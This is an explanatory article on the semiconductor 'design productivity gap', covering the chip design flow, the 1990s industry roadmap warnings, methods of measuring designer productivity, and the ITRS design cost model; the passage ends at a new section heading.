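# The design productivity gap: why better chip design tools produced bigger chips rather than shorter schedules

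## How is a chip designed, and what do design tools do?

The design productivity gap is the difference between the growth rate of the number of transistors on a chip and the growth rate of engineers' productivity, meaning how much working circuit one engineer can design in a given time. Transistors are the electrical switches that make up digital circuits, and a large modern chip has billions of them. The semiconductor industry has warned about the gap in its technology roadmaps since the 1990s. Design software has improved enormously since then, but engineers have used most of the improvement to make larger and better chips, and a chip project still takes about as long as it used to. This history matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence because AI systems run on chips and have begun to help design them.

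The design of a digital chip starts with a written description of what the chip should do and ends with a file of geometric shapes that a factory can print on silicon. Engineers do this work with specialised software called electronic design automation (EDA). *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (Pezzarossa, Schoeberl and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example, a 10-square-millimetre chip that twenty students in six groups designed together during a spring 2026 course at the Technical University of Denmark. Commercial projects go through the same steps on a much larger scale. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts the cost of bringing a leading-edge chip to market at well over $400 million, and says it takes 18 to 36 months even with hundreds of engineers.

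### From specification to code

The specification sets out what the chip must do, how fast it must run, how much power it may draw and how it connects to the devices around it. Architects then divide the chip into blocks and decide which tasks need dedicated circuits and which can run as software on a processor. The Danish chip has two main parts. One holds a processor with its memories, a display terminal and a circuit that speeds up drawing images, and the other holds six small processor cores and a network that connects them. People do most of this work, with some help from performance models, and it takes months on a large chip.

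Ambiguity in the specification can go undetected through the rest of the design process. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of a requirement to preserve throughput, which could mean one data transfer per clock tick under steady traffic or a certain average rate under bursts. If an engineer picks the wrong meaning and then writes the tests from it, the circuit will pass every test without meeting the intended requirement.

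Few teams design every block themselves. The six small cores on the Danish chip are copies of an existing open-source processor, and the students fitted their work into a ready-made frame that supplies a management processor and the chip's outside connections. A reusable block, or IP block (for "intellectual property"), is a finished circuit that engineers place in a new chip without redesigning it.

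For the new blocks, engineers write code at the register-transfer level (RTL). A register is a small store for a number, and a clock signal ticks many millions of times a second. RTL code describes how data moves between registers on each tick and how it changes on the way. For example, a few lines might describe a counter that goes up by one on every tick until a reset signal returns it to zero. Engineers run the code in simulation software to see how the circuit would behave. Writing and correcting the RTL for a large chip takes months.

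### From code to layout

Synthesis software translates the RTL into gates. A gate is a small logic circuit, such as one whose output is on only when both of its inputs are on. In the roadmap figures in the coming sections, each gate counts as four transistors. The software first converts the RTL into a generic network of simple logic and simplifies it so that signals pass through fewer stages. It then matches each part of the network to a standard cell, a small ready-drawn circuit from a library that the factory supplies. The result is a netlist, which records the cells and the connections between them.

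*Improving Chip Design Enablement for Universities in Europe* (Krupp, O'Connor et al., 2025) estimates that one line of RTL typically produces only 5 to 20 gates. MTIA 2i, a chip Meta uses to rank posts and advertisements, has 2.35 billion gates, according to *Meta's Second Generation AI Chip* (Coburn, Tang et al., 2025). At 5 to 20 gates a line, a team that described every part of the chip separately would have to write roughly 120 million to 470 million lines. Engineers avoid this in large part by repeating parts of the design. MTIA 2i, for example, contains 64 copies of one processing element.

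A cell library is made for one process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. Nodes are named in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean newer technology that fits more transistors in the same area. The Danish students used a 130 nm node, which is decades old, while Meta's chip uses a 5 nm node. A team that moves a design to another node can keep much of its RTL but has to repeat synthesis and every later step.

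During synthesis, the engineer sets targets, such as the clock rate, and reads the tool's reports. These list the number of cells, their total area and the longest chain of cells between two registers, which limits the clock rate. If the chain is too long, the engineer changes the settings or rewrites the RTL. Two pieces of RTL can behave identically in simulation but produce circuits that differ in power, performance and area (PPA), the three standard measures of a design's quality. A synthesis run on one block may take only hours, but teams repeat such runs for months.

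Physical design then turns the netlist into a layout. *OpenLayout* (2026), a paper on automating this stage, divides it into five steps:

- Floorplanning divides the chip's surface into regions for the large blocks and fixes the positions of the outside connections.
- Power planning lays down a metal grid that supplies current across the chip.
- Placement gives every cell an exact position, with wires as short and as uncrowded as possible.
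- Clock tree synthesis builds the network that carries the clock tick to all the registers at nearly the same moment.
- Routing draws the remaining wires through several layers of metal, within the factory's rules on widths and spacing.

Software computes where the components and wires go, while engineers choose the floorplan, write the scripts that run the tools, and decide what to change when a result misses its target. A poor floorplan leads to a crowded placement, which leaves less room for the clock network and the wires, so a problem that appears in routing may send the team back several steps. According to Krishna and colleagues, the worst case is a change to the RTL just before the design is finished, because engineers must undo completed work and may introduce new faults. *VeriLoC* (2025) notes that one pass through all the tools can take months, even for a large team.

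There is also no natural point at which a layout is finished, because with another month a team could usually find a somewhat better one. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors' *Design* (2001), a chapter of the chip industry's joint forecast, explains that the optimisation problems are too hard to solve exactly. The software uses approximate methods, and engineers trade density, speed and power against each other and against the time they have.

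### Verification and tape-out

Verification means checking before manufacture that a design meets its specification. It runs alongside the other work from the first RTL onwards. Verification engineers plan what to test and write testbenches, programs that feed inputs to the simulated circuit and compare its outputs with the correct ones. Simulators run the tests, often on large banks of servers. Simulation checks only the cases that are run, so engineers also use formal tools, which can prove that a stated property holds in every case the model allows. Some teams also load the design into a programmable chip to try it with real software before manufacture.

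Verification takes months on a commercial chip. Krishna and colleagues cite common estimates that it accounts for over half of total spending, and *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025) puts it at over 60% of the design cycle. In 2001 the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors counted two verification engineers for every design engineer on microprocessor teams. The first two figures are rules of thumb, but whether measured in money, time or people, checking a chip takes at least as much effort as creating it.

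Software runs a final set of checks to confirm that the layout obeys the factory's rules, its wiring matches the netlist, signals arrive in time, and the gates still do what the RTL describes. The team then sends the layout file to the factory, a step called tape-out. The Danish chip passed its checks, and the course submitted it for fabrication in May 2026.

AI software can now do much of this work on small designs. Krishna and colleagues at the company Verkor gave an AI agent a 219-word specification for a simple processor core. In 12 hours, without human help, the agent wrote the RTL and the tests, ran the layout tools, revised the design when signals arrived too late, and produced a finished layout. The core exists only as a file, because the team used a research model of a 7 nm process that no factory runs.

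### After tape-out

Manufacturing begins with the masks, the patterned plates that the factory uses to print each layer. *ZettaLith* (2025), a proposal for an AI chip, allows two to three months for preparing them at the most advanced nodes. According to the trade news site EMSNow, processing the silicon wafers takes about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, and assembly and testing can add about six more. The trade association ECIA gives a similar range, from 12 weeks to more than six months. These times are long but fairly predictable. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors reported in 2001 that manufacturing took weeks, with little uncertainty, while design and verification took months or years, with high uncertainty.

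When the first chips arrive, engineers check the power supply, the clock and the reset signal, then run test programs. Faults are harder to trace than in simulation because engineers can observe only a small part of what happens inside a finished chip. If they find a serious fault, they may be able to work around it in software. Otherwise they correct the design and repeat tape-out and manufacture, which is called a respin. A respin adds months, and Krishna and colleagues put the cost of a single tape-out at up to tens of millions of dollars.

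Much work can remain after a chip is made, as it did with Meta's MTIA 2i. In 2024 a tougher stress test caused about 1% of the servers under test to lose their connection to the chip. Coburn and colleagues traced the failure to a design flaw that let the chip's control processor and the host computer wait for each other indefinitely. Engineers avoided the deadlock by moving some data from the host's memory to the chip's own, a change they could make in firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip. They also tested about 3,000 chips at higher clock rates and raised the rate from the planned 1.1 GHz to 1.35 GHz. One of Meta's most important ranking models took eight months to go from first test on the chip to production launch, while engineers adapted the software and the model kept changing.

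A chip project therefore has two durations. The design cycle runs from the start of design to tape-out. The time to deployment also includes manufacture, testing, any respins, and the software work needed before the chip enters service. Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) states that AI hardware often reaches production about two years after designers forecast the work it will do. Meta also plans to release a new chip roughly every six months. A company can keep this interval between products short by reusing blocks and running several projects at once, even if each project takes much longer.

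### What higher productivity can buy

Design productivity is the amount of working circuit one engineer completes in a given time, usually in gates or transistors per designer-year. A simple identity connects it to the size of a project:

**design size = productivity × engineers × working time**

The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, in its table for 2001, assumes a team of 10 engineers, a design cycle of 12 months and a productivity of 1.2 million transistors per designer-year. At this rate, the team completes 12 million transistors, or 3 million gates, in one design cycle. The roadmap's model of a chip for a handheld organiser contains the same amount of logic.

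Suppose that better tools let each engineer complete twice as much. The team could use the gain in any of four ways, or in a mixture of them:

| Use of the gain | Transistors | Engineers | Design cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new tools | 12 million | 10 | 12 months |
| Twice the circuit | 24 million | 10 | 12 months |
| Half the time | 12 million | 10 | 6 months |
| Half the team | 12 million | 5 | 12 months |
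| Better PPA | 12 million | 10 | 12 months |

The last row has the same numbers as the first. A team that uses its spare hours to make the same circuit faster, smaller or less power-hungry still completes 1.2 million transistors per designer-year, so counting transistors shows no gain, even though customers get a better chip.

The identity is true by definition, whatever a team's productivity turns out to be. It doesn't imply that 20 engineers would finish in six months what 10 finish in twelve, because people in a larger team spend more time coordinating and some steps have to wait for others. The roadmap's figure is for a 10-person team.

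The identity also covers only the time up to tape-out. If manufacture and testing take 26 weeks, the upper end of EMSNow's range, a chip with a 12-month design cycle is finished after about 18 months. Halving the design cycle cuts the total to 12 months, a saving of one third. If one respin adds another 26 weeks, halving the design cycle cuts the total from 24 months to 18, a saving of one quarter. Wang makes the same point about AI tools that write RTL, arguing that producing a candidate design faster does not shorten the time needed to establish that the design is acceptable or to make the physical chip.

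Even so, a saving of a quarter or a third would be very valuable to a company racing a competitor to market. Chip designers' productivity has doubled many times since 1990, and each time the industry could have used the gain to build larger circuits, shorten projects, shrink teams or improve PPA. Which did it choose, and why?

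## What did the industry roadmaps warn about in the 1990s?

In the mid-1990s, American chip companies began to worry that their factories would soon print far more transistors than their engineers could use. They described this worry in their technology roadmaps, which covered about the next 15 years. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, published national roadmaps in 1994 and 1997. It then invited organisations in other countries to take part, and later editions were called the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. Suppliers and university researchers used the roadmaps to decide what to work on.

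### The chart and its numbers

The warning usually came with a chart of two rising lines. *Engines of Progress* (Spencer and Seitz, 1997) includes a version titled "Design productivity crisis", presented by William Spencer of SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip manufacturers. The upper line shows chip complexity growing roughly 60% a year, and the lower line shows design productivity growing about 20%. Spencer said design experts in industry, government and universities agreed that the gap was widening. The chart is credited only to "GWL ETAB Strategic Review, March 1996".

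The figures that later writers quote most often come from the design chapter of the 1997 National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. It reported that transistor counts on leading-edge chips had been growing by 58% a year, while the productivity of processor designers had historically grown by 21%. In his 2001 paper *Design Technology Productivity in the DSM Era*, Andrew Kahng, a chip design researcher at the University of California, San Diego, called the gap "famous" and used both figures to argue for more research on design tools.

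Productivity that grows by 21% a year doubles in less than four years, which most industries would envy. The difficulty comes from compounding. Over ten years, growth of 58% a year multiplies the number of transistors by about 97, and growth of 21% multiplies each engineer's output by about 6.7. The ratio between the two therefore widens about 14-fold:

**(1.58 ÷ 1.21)¹⁰ ≈ 14**

A company that wanted to use every available transistor and finish each chip as quickly as before would need 14 times as many engineers after ten years. A team of 250 would grow to about 3,600. The roadmap contains the same calculation for a single year, in which 1.58 divided by 1.21 is about 1.3, so the number of designers needed would rise by 30% a year.

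Harry Foster, a specialist in verification, later gave a milder version of the numbers. Foster (2013), in *Why the design productivity gap never happened*, attributes to SEMATECH a 1997 warning that manufacturing capability was growing by about 40% a year and design capability by about 20%. The two versions have almost the same figure for productivity, but they lead to very different forecasts:

| Source of the figures | Yearly growth in transistors | Yearly growth in productivity | Widening of the ratio in ten years |
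|---|---|---|---|
| Spencer and Seitz | 60% | 20% | 18-fold |
| National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors | 58% | 21% | 14-fold |
| Foster | 40% | 20% | 4.7-fold |

Foster does not explain the lower figure, but it probably reflects a different version of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Foster's slides, *If this stuff is so great, then why isn't everybody doing it?*, equate 58% annual growth with doubling every 18 months, and 41% with doubling every two years. The 18-month version fits the history of memory chips. The economist Flamm notes that from the mid-1970s a new generation of memory chips, with four times as many bits as the last, arrived about every three years. NISTEP, a Japanese institute for science and technology policy, likewise explains the 58% as fourfold growth in three years.

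Memory is the easiest part of a chip to design, because engineers draw one cell and repeat it. Logic takes more of their time, and the industry expected it to grow more slowly. *Taking Moore's Law Into the Next Century* (Hamilton, 1999) reproduces the 1997 roadmap's forecast that the number of logic transistors on a chip would rise from 11 million in 1997 to 1.4 billion in 2012. That is growth of 38% a year, close to Foster's 40%. The roadmap committee also moved to a two-year doubling time in the late 1990s, according to the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004).

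So the roadmap's headline figure of 58% was probably too high to compare with the productivity growth of logic designers. At 38%, the ratio grows a little under fourfold in ten years. That would still have been a serious problem, since few companies could afford to quadruple their design teams, but a much smaller one than the chart implied.

Hamilton's article also contains a version of the chart, credited to a 1997 task force of the Semiconductor Research Corporation, which funds university research for chip companies. The lines run from 1994 to 2008, but the article appeared in January 1999, so about two thirds of the chart was a projection, drawn by assuming that both growth rates would continue unchanged.

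### What the industry feared

The warnings covered several possible consequences, the first of which was that design teams would become too large to manage. In 1997 the roadmap's working group reported that teams of more than 250 to 300 people were becoming inefficient, and noted that large software projects had run into similar limits. Its members agreed that "a crisis is approaching". Hamilton thought the situation was even worse than the chart showed, because he believed much of the 21% growth had come from adding engineers. However, the roadmap's own calculation treats the 21% as growth in output per designer, as does NISTEP.

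By 2001 the warnings were mainly about cost. Kahng pointed out that if productivity lags behind the supply of transistors, the cost of designing a transistor must rise exponentially relative to the cost of making one. That year's International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors called the cost of design "the greatest threat to continuation of the semiconductor roadmap". A set of masks and the equipment to test the wafers cost about $1 million, while designing a chip routinely cost tens of millions.

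The working group illustrated the danger with its model chip for a handheld organiser. It estimated that the chip cost about $15 million to design in 2001, and would have cost $342 million if design methods had not improved since 1993. In the 2003 edition of the roadmap, which repeats the warning, the corresponding figures are $20 million and $630 million. These are estimates from a cost model, and no company would have started the project at either of the higher costs. The working group similarly concluded that without a steady supply of better tools, companies would have to put less valuable circuits on their chips.

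Spencer also listed product design time, along with cost and team size, among the major barriers to growth. The 1997 roadmap estimated that verification took a third to half of the design process, and described the methods for checking digital circuits as "just barely keeping up with complexity".

The fear with the widest consequences was that chipmakers might be unable to finance new factories. Intel had built its first factory for less than $5 million in 1970, and Spencer expected a new one to cost about $2 billion in 2000. A company can recover that much only by selling very large numbers of chips at prices that justify the newest process. If its customers' engineers can't turn the extra transistors into products that people want, those customers have little reason to pay for the new process. By 2001, "Fill the fab" (fab is the industry's word for a factory) had become the rallying cry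 for work on design tools.

Companies could easily use up spare transistors by filling the chip with memory. Kahng cites an analysis by Japanese roadmap experts, who calculated that memory would cover 94% of a chip by 2014 if productivity kept growing at its existing rate and companies spent no more effort on each design. He objected that such chips would not be valuable enough to pay for the factories.

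### Why the warning may have been overstated

Several of the people who publicised the gap were also seeking money for research to close it. Spencer argued in the same talk that the decline of the big industrial laboratories had left a hole in long-term research, and said the industry was considering tripling its investment in universities. The Semiconductor Research Corporation was already spending about $37 million a year from its members' fees. Hamilton reported that a new subsidiary would add $50 million to $60 million a year, a quarter of it from the government, and that chip design was one of its first two subjects. Kahng's 2001 paper came from one of the centres this programme funded.

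They had a reasonable case for the money. In 2002 Kahng, in *Design-Process Integration and Shared Red Bricks*, cited a survey suggesting that design software companies spent only about $4 million a year on long-term research, or 0.11% of their sales. But the same paper also gives reasons not to take roadmap figures literally. Competitors write the roadmap together, which limits how accurate it can be. Its requirements also include some deliberate "overshoot". If the industry needs a capability in a certain year, the roadmap may list it a year earlier to be safe. Kahng was describing the requirements the industry sends its suppliers, and he does not suggest that anyone inflated the 58% or deflated the 21%.

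The productivity figure was weak because the industry had little data. Richard Howard, a research director at Lucent's Bell Laboratories, commented on the 1997 roadmap in *Design and test* (1998). He agreed that the gap was growing fast, but called the measures of design productivity "still rudimentary" and noted that many companies were unwilling to reveal what their designs cost or how long they took. Anyone could look up the number of transistors on a new processor, but only its manufacturer knew how many engineers had worked on it and for how long.

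The roadmaps' wording was sometimes starker than their numbers. One passage of the 1997 roadmap refers to "the decrease in design productivity", although the same page shows productivity rising by 21% a year. Spencer was more relaxed about his forecasts. He said the industry had usually moved faster than people predicted, and he ended his talk by predicting that all his earlier predictions were wrong.

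The direction of the trend is hard to doubt, because companies in a position to know were complaining about the size of their teams. The width of the gap is less certain. Assuming 58% annual growth in transistors instead of 40% changes the ten-year forecast by a factor of three, and the productivity figure rested on data that few outsiders could check.

### What the roadmaps planned to do with higher productivity

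The roadmaps also contained targets, which show that in 1997 the planners still hoped better tools would make projects much shorter. A table in the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors calls for design cycles 20% shorter by 1999 and 55% shorter by 2012, but doesn't give the starting length in months. It also calls for reused circuits to rise from 40% of a design to 90%, and for the 21% growth rate of productivity to improve "by 30%". The last target could mean a growth rate of 27% or 51%, both of which are below 58%.

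Four years later the plan was different. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors for 2001 has a table of targets for new systems-on-chip, which combine processors, memory and other circuits on one piece of silicon. It gives the logic that each engineer in a ten-person team should complete in a year, and the length of the design cycle. Multiplying these by the size of the team gives the amount of logic in one project, shown in the last column here:

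| Year | Logic per designer-year (million transistors) | Design cycle (months) | Logic per project (million transistors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.2 | 12 | 12 |
| 2004 | 2.6 | 12 | 26 |
| 2007 | 5.9 | 11 | 54 |
| 2010 | 13.5 | 11 | 124 |
| 2013 | 37.4 | 10 | 312 |
| 2016 | 117.3 | 9 | 880 |

In the planners' projections, productivity rises about 98-fold in 15 years, or 36% a year, well above the historical rate of 21% given in the 1997 roadmap, but the design cycle falls by only a quarter. The planners therefore intended engineers to use almost all of the gain for larger designs.

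The split can be made exact. The amount of logic in a project rises 73-fold, and the team completes it 1.33 times as fast. These two factors multiply to give the 98-fold gain in productivity. Because they multiply, the fair way to compare them is by their logarithms, which add up:

**ln 98 ≈ ln 73 + ln 1.33**

**4.58 ≈ 4.29 + 0.29**

On this measure, about 94% of the gain goes into size and 6% into time.

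The planners could have chosen a very different schedule without giving up much size. At the productivity they assumed for 2016, a ten-person team with a six-month design cycle would complete about 590 million transistors, a third fewer than the 880 million planned but still 49 times as many as in 2001. This assumes that every task can be shortened in proportion, which is doubtful because a team may have to wait for a simulation or a layout run however productive its engineers are.

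All of these figures are targets, based on what a committee thought the industry would need. No team had designed an 880-million-transistor chip in nine months when the committee set them. The planners also seem to have started from the size of the chip. The model organiser chip for 2001 contains exactly as much logic as the team would complete in a year at the target rate. The 2003 edition gives the chip 4.9 million gates, or 19.6 million transistors, and its productivity target would let the same team complete 19 million. The planners most likely forecast how much logic the chip would contain, assumed a team of ten and a project of about a year, and then calculated how productive the engineers would have to be. If so, they assumed the chip would be larger and never considered whether finishing a smaller one earlier would be better.

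The 2003 targets follow the same pattern. Productivity rises from 1.9 million transistors per designer-year in 2003 to 113 million in 2018, and the design cycle again falls from 12 months to 9, so about 93% of the gain goes into size. But the dates for shorter projects had slipped by two years. In the 2001 edition, the design cycle first drops to 11 months in 2007 and reaches 9 months in 2016. In the 2003 edition, these dates are 2009 and 2018, so the first one-month saving was six years away in both editions.

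## How is a chip designer's productivity measured?

The roadmaps' warnings relied on growth rates for design productivity, and those rates depend on which circuits and whose working time are counted. Lattin (1979) estimated that a layout designer produced five to ten devices per day, including the time to check and correct the drawing. Twenty years later, a Japanese working group that contributed to the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) estimated output at 1,000 gates, or 4,000 transistors, per designer-day.

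By these figures, productivity seems to have risen at least 400-fold in twenty years. But Lattin counted only layout work, while the Japanese estimate covers the design of new logic in general. Converting days to years can also distort a comparison. The ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001), which contains the Japanese estimate, converts 1,000 gates a day into 360,000 gates a year, as if designers worked 360 days a year. With 240 working days, the annual figure would be a third lower.

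### What counts as output and effort

Memory is the easiest way to inflate the count. The roadmap's model chip for a handheld organiser has 12 million transistors of logic and 8 million of memory. Engineers produce memory arrays with software called a memory compiler, so the ITRS treats the effort as negligible and leaves memory out of its productivity figures. Including it would raise each designer's measured output by two thirds without anyone working faster. Copied cores also inflate the count, because a team that designs one processor core and places 64 copies has to connect and check them all but doesn't do 64 times the work.

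Reused blocks are harder to deal with because they do take some effort. Engineers often have to modify a block's functions, and they still have to lay it out and check it. The ITRS's *System Drivers* (2005) therefore assumes that reused logic takes half as much effort as new logic of the same size. It also calls for the reused share of a chip's logic to rise from 30% in 2005 to 90% in 2020. The average effort per gate, compared with a gate of new logic, would then be:

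**2005: 0.70 + ½ × 0.30 = 0.85**

**2020: 0.10 + ½ × 0.90 = 0.55**

The change in the mix would by itself let a team complete 1.55 times as many gates. The planners wanted chips with 34 times as much logic for the same total effort, so designers would have to become 22 times as productive at any given kind of work. Someone who counted only gates would report a 34-fold gain. A gate count also leaves out the effort of making blocks reusable. The ITRS cites estimates that a block meant for others to reuse is two to five times as hard to create as one for a single chip. If a supplier does this work, the effort doesn't appear in the chipmaker's records.

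Analog circuits, which handle continuously varying signals such as sound or radio waves, distort the count in the opposite direction. *Measuring IC and ASIC Design Productivity* (2000), a white paper from Numetrics, which sold productivity measurements, compares two chips with 100,000 transistors each, one 95% analog and the other 95% digital. The analog chip typically takes much more effort, so its designers look less productive even if they are just as good.

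Counting the effort involves just as much choice. Guthrie's patent *Method and system for measuring circuit design capability*, assigned to the research firm Collett International, includes everyone from product marketing and architecture to mask design and test engineering. A narrower count might include only the people who design the logic. On microprocessor teams with two verification engineers for every designer, adding the verification engineers cuts measured productivity to a third. Measures of hardware design also leave out software staff. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors reported in 2001 that software routinely accounted for 80% of the cost of developing embedded systems, so these measures cover at most a fifth of development spending on such systems.

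A gate count ignores PPA, so a team that improves PPA can look less productive. The 2001 roadmap gives a rule of thumb, which it calls simplistic, that a week of design time is worth about 1% in clock speed. The reasoning is that competitors' chips get faster by about that much every week. Suppose a team extends a 52-week project by ten weeks and makes the chip 10% faster. By this rule the extra speed offsets the delay, but the team's output in gates per designer-year has fallen by 16%.

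### Adjusting for difficulty

Researchers have tried to correct for these differences since at least the 1980s. Fey and Paraskevopoulos (1989), in *Studies in VLSI technology economics. IV. Models for gate array design productivity*, fitted a model to 70 designs from five large companies. Most were gate arrays, chips with ready-made gates that the designer only has to wire together. The model's predictions fit the observed productivity well, with a correlation of 0.85, but the chips were mostly of one type and had no more than 25,000 gates, which is small.

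In Numetrics's more varied collection of projects, the number of transistors explained only about 10% of the variation in effort. Numetrics called this "virtually zero correlation", which is a little too strong, because the same analysis indicates that the relationship was unlikely to be due to chance. Larger chips tended to take more work, but many large designs took less than many small ones.

The company's solution was a unit called the normalised transistor, which is meant to represent the same amount of work on any chip. Guthrie's patent describes the calculation, which has roughly this form:

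**normalised transistors = actual transistors × (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …) × e^(cz) × …**

Here each f is the fraction of the design made up of one kind of circuit, and each w is a weight for its difficulty. The exponential terms adjust for attributes such as clock speed and density. In these terms, z is how far the chip departs from the norm, and c limits the effect of that departure. With invented weights of 1 for a digital transistor and 10 for an analog one, the mostly digital chip in the earlier example would have 145,000 normalised transistors and the mostly analog one 955,000, before any other adjustments.

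Normalised transistor counts explained 52% of the variation in effort, five times as much as raw counts. But Guthrie derives the weights from records of how much effort past projects took, so some agreement with effort is built in. Numetrics does not say whether it tested the formula on projects not used to set the weights. It attributes the remaining 48% to things like engineers' skill, tools and leadership. Some of that variation could equally be difficulty that the formula failed to capture. If so, a team with an unusually hard chip would still look unproductive.

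These measurements at least came from real projects. Ron Collett, the chief executive of Numetrics, drew on more than ten years of them in his 2010 article *The rise and fall of productivity*. He reported that productivity was rising in absolute terms but falling relative to the complexity of designs, and that design teams had been growing steadily. The management consultancy McKinsey later offered the Numetrics service. According to McKinsey's *Numetrics by the numbers*, the database covers more than 2,000 chip projects. The method and the data are proprietary, so outsiders can't check the results.

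Andrew Kahng and his collaborators tried an open alternative. *METRICS* (Fenstermaker, George and colleagues, 2000) describes a system for recording what happens during a design project, on the principle that engineers must measure a process before they can improve it. According to Kahng's *Measure or Die*, the software collects data from the design tools and the team's communications without interrupting anyone's work, then compares them with data from earlier projects. A manager could use the results to predict how many people a project will need or to decide whether to continue it. This would give a company much better information about its own projects, but an industry-wide figure would require competitors to pool their records.

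### The roadmap's cost model

The most influential estimates came from the ITRS Design Cost Model, which the roadmap's design group introduced in 2001. At the group's request, the research firm Gartner/Dataquest measured productivity at 4,000 gates per designer-year in 1990. It then assigned a percentage gain to each major improvement in design methods, which brought the figure to 91,000 gates in 2001, an increase of about 33% a year.

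The gains look more like expert judgements than separate measurements. Of the five improvements up to 2001, two have a gain of exactly 38.9% and another two exactly 63.6%, although the improvements involve quite different kinds of work. The appendix that sets out the model does not describe the projects behind the numbers.

The model converts productivity into money with a simple formula:

**design cost = gates ÷ gates per designer-year × cost of one designer-year**

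The cost of a designer-year has two parts. Salary and overheads start at $181,568 in 1990 and grow by 5% a year, reaching about $311,000 in 2001. Design tools start at $99,301 per engineer and grow by 3.9% a year, reaching about $151,000. Together they come to $462,000, about 1% more than the $456,600 implied by the roadmap's published totals. With the published figure, the organiser chip's 3 million gates of logic cost:

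**at 2001 productivity: 3,000,000 ÷ 91,000 ≈ 33 designer-years, or about $15 million**

**at 1990 productivity: 3,000,000 ÷ 4,000 = 750 designer-years, or about $342 million**

The roadmap presents the difference, $327 million, as a measure of what better design technology contributed. But the $342 million is the cost of "the same SOC" (system-on-chip), so the comparison assumes that a company would have designed an identical chip whatever the price. With 1990 methods, the 33 designer-years that $15 million pays for would have produced 132,000 gates, or about 4% of the chip. A company with that budget would have designed a much smaller chip or put more of the product's functions into software.

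The benefit to the company therefore depends on what the chip is worth. Suppose it expects to earn $50 million from the chip before paying for the design. It would make a profit of $35 million with 2001 methods but lose $292 million with 1990 methods, so without the newer methods it would cancel the project. Better tools are worth at most $35 million to this company, and less if it could have made some profit from a smaller chip. The benefit would be the full $327 million only if the chip were worth at least $342 million.

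The model also uses 2001 tool prices for the 750 engineers, although they are supposed to be working with 1990 methods. Using the 1990 price would lower the higher estimate by about a tenth, which matters far less than the assumption about chip size.

That assumption matters more with every year the model covers. *Measuring Progress and Value of IC Implementation Technology*, a 2016 paper by Kahng, Lee and Li, describes the model's last version, from 2013. That version estimated that designing a portable consumer chip in 2013 cost $45.4 million, including software. It estimated that without the improvements made since 2000, the cost would have been $1 billion in 2013 and would reach $70 billion in 2028. No company would spend $70 billion designing one consumer chip, so the figure mostly reflects how much larger chips became once design was cheap.

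### Rival estimates

Other productivity figures from contributors to the roadmap varied widely. For 1999, the Gartner/Dataquest series gives 56,000 gates per designer-year, while the Japanese group estimated 360,000 for new logic and 720,000 for reused logic, roughly 6 and 13 times as high. The 2001 roadmap's table of targets also conflicts with its cost model. The table's target for 2001 is 1.2 million transistors per designer-year, or 300,000 gates, while the cost model uses 91,000 gates, or about 0.36 million transistors.

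The table below applies each figure to the organiser chip, at the same $456,600 per designer-year:

| Estimate | Gates per designer-year | Designer-years | Design cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner/Dataquest, 1990 | 4,000 | 750 | $342 million |
| Gartner/Dataquest, 1999 | 56,000 | 54 | $24 million |
| Gartner/Dataquest, 2001 | 91,000 | 33 | $15 million |
| Roadmap target, 2001 | 300,000 | 10 | $4.6 million |
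| Japanese group, new logic, 1999 | 360,000 | 8.3 | $3.8 million |
| Japanese group, reused logic, 1999 | 720,000 | 4.2 | $1.9 million |

At the cost model's rate, a team of ten would need 3.3 years to design the chip, instead of the one year in the roadmap's targets. Those targets are weak evidence of what engineers could do, because the planners probably derived them from the chip's expected size. The Japanese estimate is harder to dismiss, and the roadmap does not explain why it is so much higher. The two groups may have counted different staff or had different kinds of chips in mind.

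The 2001 roadmap argues that the savings from better design technology would be even larger with the Japanese figures. This is true only if the Japanese group would also have put productivity in 1990 at 4,000 gates. If it counted more generously in every year, its figure for 1990 would have been higher too, and the savings might be no larger. Joining the two series gives a 90-fold rise in productivity over nine years, or 65% a year, while the Gartner/Dataquest series alone gives a 14-fold rise, or 34% a year.

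So the absolute level of productivity around 2000 is uncertain by a factor of at least six. A figure such as "91,000 gates per engineer per year" is too imprecise for planning a project or ranking two companies. Growth within a single series is more reliable, because the error cancels out if the counting rule is too strict or too generous in every year. A company can also usefully compare its own successive chips if they are similar in type and it counts the same staff each time.

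Even within one series, the growth rate measures something different if designs reuse more circuits. The steps that Gartner/Dataquest attributes to reuse multiply productivity by about 6, out of a total gain of 23-fold. The other improvements multiply it by only 3.7, or about 13% a year. The overall rate of 33% a year is a reasonable guide to how quickly the labour needed per gate fell, which matters for the cost of a chip, while the 13% is closer to how quickly engineers got better at designing new logic. The 1997 roadmap's figure of 21% for processor designers falls between the two.

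None of these figures shows how long a project took. Thirty-three designer-years could mean 33 people for one year or 11 people for three. Guthrie considered using development time to judge a chip's difficulty, but preferred total effort because managers can shorten a project by assigning more people. For the same reason, evidence that productivity rose can't show whether schedules became shorter.

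### Measures since 2013

The Design Cost Model ended with the 2013 edition of the roadmap. Three years later, Kahng, Lee and Li wrote that it was "still unknown" how to measure the contribution of design automation to finished products. They proposed starting with the narrower task of measuring the tools' performance.

Kahng and colleagues ran four versions of a leading layout tool, released between 2010 and 2015, on three small open-source designs. With a 45 nm cell library, the oldest version produced layouts with 13% more wire and 9% higher power consumption than the newest, and took 31% longer to run. With a 28 nm library, the two oldest versions could not complete the one design they tried, leaving more than 5,000 violations of the factory's rules. A count of gates per designer-year would not reflect the savings in wire and power. The experiment did not involve a design team, so it could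 not measure how much engineering time the newer versions saved.

The same paper describes a more direct measure of schedules. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had started a programme called Circuit Realization at Faster Timescales to cut the design time of complex chips from years to months. One proposed route would reduce it from 130 weeks to 30 with no loss of performance at a given power. These figures were a goal, not a result, but they are design times for chips of the same quality, which are needed to tell whether better tools had made projects shorter.

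## How did each new level of description let engineers design more?

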